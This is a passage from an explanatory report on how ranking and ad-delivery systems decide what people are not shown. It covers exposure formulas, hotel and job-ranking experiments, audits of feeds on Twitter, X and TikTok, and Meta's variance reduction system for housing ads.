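Newer models may well do better at this test, but the difficulty persists in practice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined models that check AI-written notes of medical appointments. A judge can point to a wrong dose in a note, but if the note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be true. A panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications.

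The researchers also used an automated search to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the winning version had the judge make lists. For example, the judge might list every allergy the patient mentioned and then look for each one in the note. This turns a search for something missing into a series of checks for something present, which models are better at.

Checking a text for omissions requires a list of what it should include. For a medical note, a recording of the appointment can supply that list, and doctors largely agree that an allergy belongs in the note. An answer about a disputed election or a war is harder to check because people disagree about which facts a complete answer would contain. An auditor who reports that a chatbot left something out has to defend the claim that it should have been included.

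## What people lose when they are not shown something

A woman looking for work may use Facebook every day and never see an ad for a job she could have got. She loses a chance at the job rather than the job itself, since she might not have applied, or the employer might have chosen somebody else. A tenant who never hears of a flat, or a school leaver who never hears of a course, loses a similar chance.

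Sellers, authors and job applicants can lose out when people don't see them. A hotel near the bottom of a list may be just what a traveller wants, but it won't get the booking if the traveller stops scrolling before reaching it. AI shopping agents make sales less predictable. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that the effect of position differs from model to model, so a product's sales could fall when an agent's maker updates the model, even if the product and its price stay the same.

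Other losses build up slowly. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) cites research showing that skewed image search results change what people believe about occupations. Someone who searches for pictures of chief executives and sees almost only men may come away with a less accurate idea of who does the job, even though they haven't missed any particular picture.

People can also lose out when they see as many offers as everyone else, if the offers are worse. When Meta's software showed for-profit college ads to relatively more Black users, those users didn't necessarily see fewer college ads overall, so anyone who only counted ads would miss the harm.

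In most of these cases, many people each lose a small chance of a benefit. Suppose skewed ad delivery keeps a job ad from 10,000 women who would otherwise have seen it, and one viewer in 2,000 gets a job through the ad. On average, five women miss out on a job, and nobody, including the platform, can tell which five.

Albert notes in *Don’t count on Meta’s new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* that people who lose out because they are not shown an ad rarely realise it or seek redress. A platform may therefore receive no complaints about an ad even if it hid the ad from half the people who would have wanted it.

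### How attention falls down a list

Researchers often estimate an item's exposure from its rank with this formula:

Exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The formula is a convention from research on search engines, and attention in a real list may fall faster or more slowly. The formula depends only on an item's place, so the second item gets 0.63 whether it is almost as good as the first or far worse.

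Singh and Joachims give the example of a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's score is the share of employers who would find that person relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If the website sorts by score, the men take the top three places and get an average exposure of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for the women.

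The women are only 0.03 behind on merit but get 45% less exposure. (The paper gives 30%, but its formula yields 45%.) Singh and Joachims add that this gap in merit might exist only because 3% of employers are biased. Without that bias, the two groups would have equal merit and could each average 0.55 in exposure. The bias of those few employers would then have reduced the women's exposure by about 29%.

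### What a fair share of attention would be

Putting the most relevant item first suits the person searching. Singh and Joachims think this is fine for books in a library, but that a ranking of people or their work should also be fair to the people being ranked. They call this goal fairness of exposure, and show how to calculate the most useful ranking that meets whichever definition of it a designer chooses.

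One definition gives each group the same average exposure. The website would show different employers different orders, so that men and women both averaged 0.55. When the applicants are so closely matched, the ranking stays almost as useful to employers. In a nearly identical example, the paper's measure of usefulness fell from 3.82 to 3.80. But the rule ignores merit, so the three women would still take about every second place even if almost no employer wanted them.

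Another definition makes exposure proportional to merit:

Exposure of group A / merit of group A = exposure of group B / merit of group B

The men would then average 0.56 and the women 0.54. A variant requires clicks to be proportional to merit. Better items already get more clicks per view, so this gives the groups nearly equal exposure. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes a looser rule that stops a better item from getting more than its proportional share but allows a weaker one to exceed its share.

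Equal treatment of groups can still leave individuals badly off, since the same woman could always be placed sixth. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies the proportional rule to each person. No single list can satisfy this rule, because two equally good applicants can't both come first, so the paper adds up each person's attention and merit over many lists. If two applicants score 0.80 and 0.79, the better one should come first just over half the time instead of always.

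Software by Biega and colleagues tracks the total attention each person has received and the total their merit would justify. It reorders each new list to reduce the shortfalls, as long as the list's quality stays above a set level. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention, whatever their scores, in lists of election candidates and in cases where the scores are probably biased and nobody can reliably correct them.

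Any standard based on merit depends on how well the system measures merit. If the women's scores are lower only because some employers are prejudiced, the proportional rule still passes on that prejudice but no longer magnifies it. Equal exposure removes the effect of the prejudice but also overrides real differences in merit. The choice between the two rules hardly matters when scores are as close as these, because both give the women far more than 0.39. It matters a lot when scores are far apart, and the better rule then depends on whether the scores are trustworthy.

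### Hotels in random order

The effect of rank on people's choices is hard to measure because the items at the top are usually better. Expedia, the travel website, avoided this problem between November 2012 and June 2013 by showing some customers hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them in random order.

People still clicked on hotels in the first five places 6.2 percentage points more often than on hotels from 21st place down, a large gap given that they clicked on only about 4% of the hotels in these lists. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

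Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its place in the list did not affect whether they booked it. Hotels low in the list evidently got fewer bookings because fewer people looked at them, not because people who looked thought less of them. Ursu also looked at the ads for unnamed discount hotels that Expedia put at fixed points in many lists. These ads pushed the next hotel down a place without changing the order of the hotels, and that hotel got fewer clicks, which suggests that people simply tire of looking.

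Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels placed higher also got more bookings per click, because Expedia had put better hotels there. A researcher without the random lists could easily have attributed the higher booking rate to rank. Ursu estimates that a move of one place is worth $2.64 on average, while earlier estimates from ordinary rankings were as high as $35.

A low ranking hurts attractive hotels most. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, found in the same data that each position further down the list reduced the chance of a click by 0.19 percentage points on average. The effect was more than three times as large for hotels with very attractive features as for those with unattractive ones, which get few clicks to begin with.

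The exact effect sizes may not hold for all travellers, because the data left out searches without a click and included more bookings than normal, and people now often search on phones.

Greminger also used a model to test whether ranking hotels for revenue would steer travellers to worse ones. Compared with random order, the revenue ranking raised revenue by up to 14.93% and still made travellers 0.92% better off, close to the 0.98% gain from the ranking that was best for them. So a company can make money from a ranking without harming its customers. But this result depends on the website taking the same percentage from every hotel. A website that took a larger percentage from some hotels would have a reason to put them first even if travellers liked them less.

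### Jobs people were shown

For jobs, the best evidence comes from Sweden's public job board. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) randomised 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Some users saw a personal list of recommended jobs, and only some vacancies could appear in the lists.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues found that recommending a vacancy to someone made them 10% more likely to work there. Users who got recommendations also had 0.65% higher employment over the following six months. The 10% overstates what a person loses by not seeing a vacancy, because many people who took a recommended job would otherwise have taken a similar one. After allowing for this, the researchers put the gain at about 2%.

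The 10% effect was twice as large for people who were young, unemployed or had little education. Employers seem to have lost less from being left out. Vacancies that could appear in the lists got 2% more applications, but firms with more of these vacancies didn't hire significantly more people. The results are preliminary, and the experiment measures the loss only indirectly because it added recommendations for some people instead of skewing ads away from others.

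A ranking can also waste people's attention on jobs they would like but can't get. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that a vacancy's value to a job seeker depends on both how much they would gain from the job and how likely they are to get it. Suppose, leaving out the cost of applying, that job A would be worth 10 to someone who has a 2% chance of getting it, and job B would be worth 6 with a 10% chance:

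Job A: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2

Job B: 0.10 × 6 = 0.6

A system that ranks by appeal puts A first, though B is worth three times as much. In two randomised trials with French job seekers, rankings that combined both kinds of information did much better than those that used only one. The researchers judged the rankings partly by clicks and applications and partly by their own model of what job seekers gain, so the trials don't show how many more people found work. A ranking based on predicted applications came close to the best one, which suggests that people need not lose much when a system ranks by a well-chosen proxy.

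Recommending popular listings can also draw attention away from listings where it would do more good. Timee, a Japanese app for short shifts, let workers save kinds of job and notified them when an employer posted a shift of that kind. It recommended the jobs workers were most likely to save, so recommendations were concentrated on popular jobs with few openings. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, moved recommendations toward jobs short of workers. They tried this for a month in one prefecture, with a neighbouring one for comparison, and found about nine more matches a day. With only two prefectures, something else could have caused the difference. The share of shifts filled didn't detectably change.

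VolunteerMatch, a website that connects volunteers with organisations, kept showing the same few opportunities at the top of its search results. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* describes a new ranking that moved an opportunity down each time a volunteer got in touch. In trials in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California, 8% more opportunities received at least one contact each week, with no significant fall in total contacts. Some organisations had evidently gone without volunteers because of their place in the list, since volunteers contacted them once their opportunities were easier to see. VolunteerMatch has since made the new ranking its default, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*.

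### Authors who don't know they were demoted

When a platform demotes an author's posts without saying so, people often call it shadow banning. The author can usually see that fewer people read a post, but not why.

Suppose an author's posts normally reach between 500 and 1,500 people, and the platform cuts their reach by 40%. A post that would have reached 1,000 people reaches 600, which is still within the normal range. The author would need to compare many posts to notice the drop. Even then, it might have come from a quiet month or from readers losing interest.

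Authors may not be able to tell from readers' responses that a post was demoted, either. If ranking affects posts as it affects hotels on Expedia, people who see a demoted post will like it about as often as they would have if it had ranked higher. The author would see a normal response from a smaller audience, as if fewer people had been online.

Authors can also wrongly blame a hidden penalty when people just didn't care for their posts, so their reports are weak evidence of how common shadow banning is. A platform could measure the losses from demotion by demoting a random sample of posts and comparing them with the rest, but outsiders can't run that experiment.

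A short demotion might also have a lasting effect. If early luck determines later exposure, as it did under popularity ranking in the simulation by Morini and colleagues, a post demoted for its first few hours might never catch up, and its author might conclude that the post was no good. The simulation didn't test demotion, though.

When the simulated feeds gave priority to accounts that users followed, ranking by popularity also favoured authors who already had many connections. A new author would probably find it harder to recover from a demotion than a famous author, who already has more readers.

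### Whether one missed ad matters

Missing one job ad may matter little, because people also hear about jobs from friends, other websites and notices in shop windows, and there will be another ad next week. The Swedish results partly support this, since many people who took a recommended job would otherwise have found something similar. Platforms also differ. The 2021 audit found clear skews in job ads on Facebook but little sign of them on LinkedIn, so a woman who missed an ad on Facebook might see it on LinkedIn.

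Meta makes a related argument, that any differences even out at scale. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who used to lead the legal team behind that lawsuit, replies with a 1950 US Supreme Court ruling on segregated railways. The court held that it is "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service" that similar passengers are served on average. The comparison is imperfect, because a passenger asks for a seat and knows about the refusal, while nobody is entitled to see a particular ad. But the court's point about averages still applies to someone who needed a job and was not shown the ad for it.

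Whether the differences even out depends on their direction. Suppose 20 employers advertise jobs that would suit a man and a woman equally well. If he has a 10% chance of seeing each ad and she has a 5% chance, the chance of seeing none of them is:

For him: 0.90²⁰ = 12%

For her: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

If ten of the ads were skewed toward men and ten toward women by the same amount, the man and the woman would each have a 21% chance of seeing none of them. Meta's argument works in that case, provided the two sets of jobs are equally good. If the ads skewed toward women are for worse-paid work, she is still worse off than he is, even though she sees as many ads.

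Seeing more ads doesn't guarantee seeing more of the useful ones either. Brody cites Carnegie Mellon University research on credit ads that weren't targeted by sex. Women saw more ads on average, but 58% of the credit ads reached a larger share of men than of women. The tilt is fairly mild, but it would matter more if the same people were also missing ads for jobs and flats.

Other ways of hearing about something help most when they don't share the same skew. Lambrecht and Tucker found that women cost more to reach on several platforms, so an employer on a small budget may miss the same women on all of them. The Swedish effects were largest for young, unemployed and less educated people, perhaps because they have fewer contacts who could tell them about a job. Timing also matters, because a cheap flat may be gone by the time a friend mentions it, whereas someone who misses an ad for shoes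 can buy shoes tomorrow.

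## Detecting what was not shown

Someone who saves every post in their feed for a month still has no record of what the software left out. To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the saved posts with a record of what the person could have seen. The platform has the best such record, because its software lists candidate posts before choosing which to show. Outsiders rarely get that list, so they have to find a substitute.

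For ads, the substitute can be a second ad, as in a paired-ad audit. Auditors of feeds have tried several others:

| Method | Baseline | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | Accounts with a different history, or the same account's chronological feed | Low per account, until the platform blocks them | Scripts don't behave like people |
| Data donated by users | Posts by the accounts each volunteer follows | Recruiting volunteers | Volunteers are few, and may be unusual |
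| Browser tools | The same person's other feed, or the same feed in another order | Paying people to install them | Phone apps, and posts that never reach the browser |
| The platform's own trials | A random group of users without ranking | Low for the platform, but outsiders can't run them | The company decides what to study and publish |
| Tests for shadow banning | The reach a post would normally get | Low | Low reach may only mean low interest |

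*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) used scripted Twitter accounts with no political preferences. Accounts that started by following right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted toward the centre and even began to spread conservative material. The accounts' own preferences can't explain this drift. But their feeds also depended on whom they followed and what those people posted, so the drift can't be attributed to Twitter's ranking alone.

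Donated data comes from real people, but usually not many of them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* included 51 far-left volunteers. Among the accounts these volunteers followed, Twitter's ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). The estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, but the interval ran from −32.8% to +12.4%, so the audit can't establish that Twitter reduced the visibility of those posts.

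A browser extension can change a feed as well as record it. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used one to show each participant Twitter's ranked timeline for one week and its chronological timeline for another. Participants' behaviour changed more than their opinions of the platform and its news did.

### Twitter's own trial

The control group that Twitter kept on its chronological timeline was 1% of its users worldwide. Huszár and colleagues compared it with a sample of 4% of the other users, and counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Their measure was:

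Amplification = (share of the ranked group reached / share of the control group reached − 1) × 100%

Between April and August 2020, Twitter's ranked timeline amplified tweets from Canada's Liberals by 43% and tweets from its Conservatives by 167%. In the UK, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

These figures treat each party as a single author. When the researchers measured politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person only once, even if that person sees posts from several of its politicians.

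Suppose ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200. In the chronological timeline, Party A's two politicians reach separate audiences, 200 people in all. The ranked timeline shows them both to the same 200 people, so the party's reach doesn't grow. Party B's two politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological timeline but separate audiences of 200 in the ranked one, so the party's reach quadruples to 400. Similarly, the claim that Twitter amplified the right was true of parties' combined audiences but not of the typical politician.

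Ranking affected even this control group's feeds, because its members saw retweets by people who used the ranked timeline. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate the true effect.

### Agents that keep their behaviour fixed

Researchers who compare test accounts often vary two things at once. If they set up one account as a young progressive and another as an older conservative, and the feeds differ, the cause could be the ages on the profiles or the posts the accounts liked. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, by Morosini, Cen and colleagues, describes an audit designed to separate the two.

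They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, sex, race, education, location and political type based on US survey and census data. The language model GPT-4o read each post on X in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All copies of a persona used the same instructions, so they followed the same rule whatever profile information X received.

The researchers then changed one thing that X could see. They changed age through the birth date given at registration, sex through the display name, and location through the internet address. For example, one persona was a man from Arizona aged 30 to 49. Some of its copies were registered as over 65 but still behaved like the younger man.

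The quantity they wanted to estimate is the difference in expected outcomes:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the agent's fixed way of behaving, S is the information the platform receives, such as age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of S. Y is the outcome, such as the share of posts that are toxic, and E is the expected value. If copies of the agent with a stated age of 70 get 6% toxic posts and copies with a stated age of 35 get 5%, the estimate of Δ is 1 percentage point. Apart from chance, the difference must come from how X responds to the stated age.

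The plan was for 1,120 accounts, the number given in the paper's abstract, with 80 for each persona. Of these, 294 failed verification checks and did not run, leaving 826. They browsed for up to 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for four ten-minute sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological feed of accounts it followed. Together they recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

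The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the followed-accounts feed. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Kind of post | Share of followed-accounts feed | Change in ranked feed | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
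| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts rose by 39.2% from a base of 3.9%, so they made up about 5.4% of the ranked feed.

The clearest omission is the 17% drop in left-leaning posts shown to right-leaning accounts, compared with their followed-accounts feed. Left-leaning accounts instead saw 22% more right-leaning posts. The drop for right-leaning accounts is small in absolute terms. If left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of their followed-accounts feed, which is the average, they lost about one post in a hundred. Their starting share was probably lower, which would make the loss smaller still.

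The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because it captures everything that changes when a user switches feeds, including the addition of posts by people they don't follow. X also influenced the baseline, because the agents had chosen whom to follow from its page of suggested accounts.

The agents' habits may also have affected the amount of amplification, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts, which is surely more than most people do. If left-leaning agents opened the replies to toxic posts, X might have treated that as interest and shown them more. The political split also rests on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, all using new accounts just after an election.

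### What an average can hide

An audit that reports only an average can miss opposite effects on different groups, as the last row of the table shows. Across all accounts, X barely changed how often people saw widely followed authors, but right-leaning accounts saw them 38% more often and left-leaning accounts 11% less often.

The results for age, sex and location look similar. Pooling all the personas gave the researchers 18 effects to test, three attributes for each of six kinds of post. Only two passed the usual 5% threshold. An older age increased the extra toxic posts in the ranked feed by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising posts by 1.60 points.

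Two significant results out of 18 tests are weak evidence. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Neither result remained significant after a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

Testing each persona separately gave 252 effects, of which 26 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, so perhaps half of the 26 are real, but nobody can tell which. A single significant result, such as an effect of sex on one persona's political posts, therefore isn't enough to show discrimination.

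A better test checks whether all the persona effects for one kind of post could be zero at once. Morosini and colleagues ran this test for each of the six kinds and rejected that possibility every time. For left-leaning posts, seven persona effects were significant even though the pooled effects were close to zero. X seems to respond to profile details, but the same change can bring one persona more of a kind of post and another persona less.

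Each version of a persona had only about 15 accounts, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. A regulator could use the results to decide where to look next. To show that X treats a particular group differently, someone would need to choose a few of these effects in advance and test them on new accounts.

### Two audits of TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so a feed of followed accounts is less useful as a baseline. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared accounts with opposite politics. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones. Most of the accounts first played up to 400 either Democratic or Republican videos over a day, and the rest skipped this step. All of them then played TikTok's recommendations for six days.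 Of the 567 runs, 323 succeeded.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats.

To test whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular that year, the researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend based only on public metrics such as likes, comments and plays. The real skew was larger than the models predicted. But TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see, so popularity that the public metrics miss could still be the cause.

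The starting videos weren't perfectly matched either. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's software may have responded to the kind of channel as well as its politics. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't determine the mechanism.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a disappearance in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They gave 32 accounts an interest in climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or US politics by having each watch 25 videos on its topic. For the next 15 days, each account watched and liked recommended videos that a language model judged to match its topic and opinion. The accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral baseline.

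The eight accounts interested in politics received 5,117 videos on the subject. The flat-earth accounts received 735, the vaccine accounts 126, and the climate accounts just 6. Cooking videos took over the feeds of all three of the latter groups. Hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about US politics, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap.

TikTok may have been holding back topics that attract misinformation. If so, it held back climate videos from accounts that accepted climate science as well as from those that denied it. But the software could also have dropped the topic without any rule against it. An account could only like climate videos that TikTok showed it, so if few appeared in the first days, the software would have had little evidence of interest in climate and plenty of interest in cooking. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

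The two audits also found skews in different political directions. When Pecher and colleagues had four accounts watch videos from both sides of US politics in January 2026, TikTok recommended mostly left-leaning videos. Four accounts is a very small sample, and the news had changed since 2024, but the result suggests that a skew found in one election year may not last.

### Whether a different feed changes people's views

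Test accounts have no opinions, so they can't show whether visibility and ranking choices affect what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The main results cover 4,965 people, some of whom also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

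News outlets wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% of those in the ranked feed. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions to the right. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Neither party loyalty nor hostility toward the other party changed significantly.

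Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. People who initially chose the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation suggested that earlier ranking can distort a chronological baseline, and this experiment found the same among real users. Afterwards, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't switched. Morosini's agents largely avoided this problem because they followed only 13 new accounts in total while browsing.

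The experiment also can't separate the effect of the missing news from that of the added activists, because both changed together. Re-ranking a feed can isolate the effect of one kind of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to show 1,256 consenting X users more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. In the ten-day experiment, seeing such posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. But an extension like this can't restore a post that X never sent to the browser.

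### Low reach or low interest

Users who suspect a shadow ban have the same problem with baselines. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey of how people had concluded they were shadow banned. The two most common ways were noticing a drop in engagement (44%) and checking from a second account (42%).

Dull posts also lose engagement, so checking from a second account is a better way to detect outright hiding, such as a post missing from search results. But in a personalised feed, a post's absence from one account's feed is weak evidence about what other accounts see. If X normally shows a post to 1% of the people who could see it, a second account will probably not be shown it, whether or not the post was penalised.

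A gap in views between two similar posts doesn't prove that the platform demoted one of them, though many people treat it as proof. Suppose a creator posts two videos about the same protest, and one gets 10,000 views and the other 1,000. Someone outside the platform couldn't tell whether it demoted the second video or whether the first few viewers scrolled past, so that the software predicted little interest and stopped showing it.

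Platforms reduce reach for many reasons. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) lists fighting spam, limiting repetitive or self-promotional posts, and penalizing links to competing platforms. It looks for signs of reduced visibility across posts, users and networks, which can reveal patterns that no single author could see. But posts with links may get fewer views even without a penalty, because readers may dislike leaving the site.

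A randomized test would be more convincing. Researchers could take many pairs of similar posts, add a link to a rival platform to one randomly chosen post in each pair, and compare how many people saw each post. Even then, an auditor would need to rule out that the software had correctly predicted less interest in posts with links.

### What stands in an auditor's way

Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated accounts, and the software that detects spammers' accounts can also detect researchers' accounts. Morosini's team added pauses between actions, staggered the creation of accounts, and gave each an internet address in the right state. X still locked some accounts until they passed an email check. An auditor who can't browse much faster than a person needs more accounts to collect more data, and more accounts are easier to detect.

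Bot detection can remove part of the baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues ran politically neutral accounts only in Georgia, because using more phones to cover New York and Texas would have raised the risk that TikTok would detect them. TikTok then increased its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the data collection before they could test whether the skew continued after the election.

The law varies by country. Morosini and colleagues cite the US case *Sandvig v. Barr* as allowing researchers to break terms of service. But that case concerned criminal liability under an anti-hacking law, so a platform can still close the researchers' accounts. Pecher and colleagues relied on an EU provision for research into systemic risks.

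Paying real users avoids fake accounts but has other drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always had. Their sample was also too small to compare effects between groups reliably.

Platforms could make much of this work unnecessary by recording, for a random sample of screens, all the candidates, their scores, and the reason for each exclusion. Bekavac and Mayer had X's code but no such records. With those records, an auditor could tell whether a missing post was never a candidate, scored too low, or was removed by a filter.

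## Correcting skewed delivery: Meta's variance reduction system

In 2023 Meta began running its variance reduction system, which measures skew in the delivery of each US housing ad and adjusts the ad's bids to reduce it. Meta built the system to settle a government lawsuit. The settlement put the company under a federal court's oversight until 27 June 2026.

### From targeting to delivery

Facebook first tried to prevent discrimination by restricting advertisers. In March 2019 it settled with civil rights groups and agreed to limit the targeting of housing, job and credit ads. Fortune (2019) reported that advertisers would have to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, and that anyone would be able to look up housing ads aimed at people elsewhere in the country.

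According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, a US housing or job ad must still target all genders and all adults. The advertiser can't select postcodes, and any area it chooses must extend at least 15 miles from the centre.

But the settlement did not change how Facebook delivered ads, so its software could still show an ad mostly to men when the advertiser had targeted everyone. Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even without these targeting options. ProPublica interviewed advertisers who were surprised to learn that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

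The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the Justice Department took the case to court on 21 June 2022. The Justice Department alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into the software that predicted which ads were relevant to them, and that this produced a gap between the people eligible to see housing ads and the people who saw them.

The court approved a settlement six days later. The penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. That is a trivial sum for Meta, so the settlement's value depended on how well the company changed its software. Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. This tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found demographic bias in it despite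 the 2019 limits.

### How the settlement measures skew

The settlement's definition of an eligible audience is slightly narrower than the usual one. It covers people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The system then compares two shares for each group:

Eligible ratio = the group's share of all ad impressions among eligible people in the past 30 days

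Delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions

The eligible ratio is calculated from impressions, so heavy Facebook users affect it more than light users do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible for an ad, and in the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. Men account for 30,000 of the 50,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%, although they are half the people. Under the settlement, an ad with 60% of its impressions among men would count as perfectly balanced.

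This is a reasonable way to account for how much time people spend on the site, but it also makes the standard depend on how many ads Meta had already shown each group. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that a standard for fair delivery should not depend on earlier delivery.

Variance, the settlement's measure of skew, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

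Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and an ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is:

½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10

This means 10% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression appears twice, once as a shortfall for men and once as an excess for women.

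The calculation for race uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Because it adds up differences in percentage points, a small group can lose most of its share without producing a large variance. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 12% but get only 3% of an ad's impressions, and the other 9 percentage points go to white users. The variance is 9%, within the settlement's 10% threshold, although Black users got only a quarter of the impressions that their eligible ratio implies.

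The system also measures sex and race separately, which can hide the exclusion of a group defined by both. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up 25% of the eligible audience. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black women have seen the ad.

### Changing the bids

While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures its variance and multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win an auction. The job ad in the earlier auction example scored 0.035 for a man and 0.015 for a woman, against a best rival at 0.020, so it reached only men. The system could raise the bid for women from 1.00 to 1.60 or cut the bid for men to 0.40:

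For a woman, with the higher bid: 1.60 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.021

For a man, with the lower bid: 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.017

A higher bid for women wins auctions to show them the ad, and a lower bid for men loses auctions to show it to them. Both reduce the skew among the ad's viewers once the ad has reached some men, but only the higher bid shows the ad to any women, and it costs the advertiser more.

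A machine learning model chooses whether to adjust each bid up or down. It receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, it has the same effect as using sex and race directly. To shift an ad toward women, the model must raise bids for women more often than for men, so its summary of each viewer must contain information that correlates with sex. The software that caused the skew could also use information that correlates with sex and race.

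To measure variance, Meta uses the sex that users report and excludes impressions from users whose sex it doesn't know. It estimates race from surname and postcode, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. These estimates are often wrong, which usually makes skew look smaller than it is, so Meta's reported race variance may be too low.

Meta also adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues question the need for this, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. The noise makes Meta's figures harder to check, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to the noise.

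### The targets and the reviewer

Under the settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on the share of housing ads that had to have a variance within 10% and the share that had to be within 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with results from two editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

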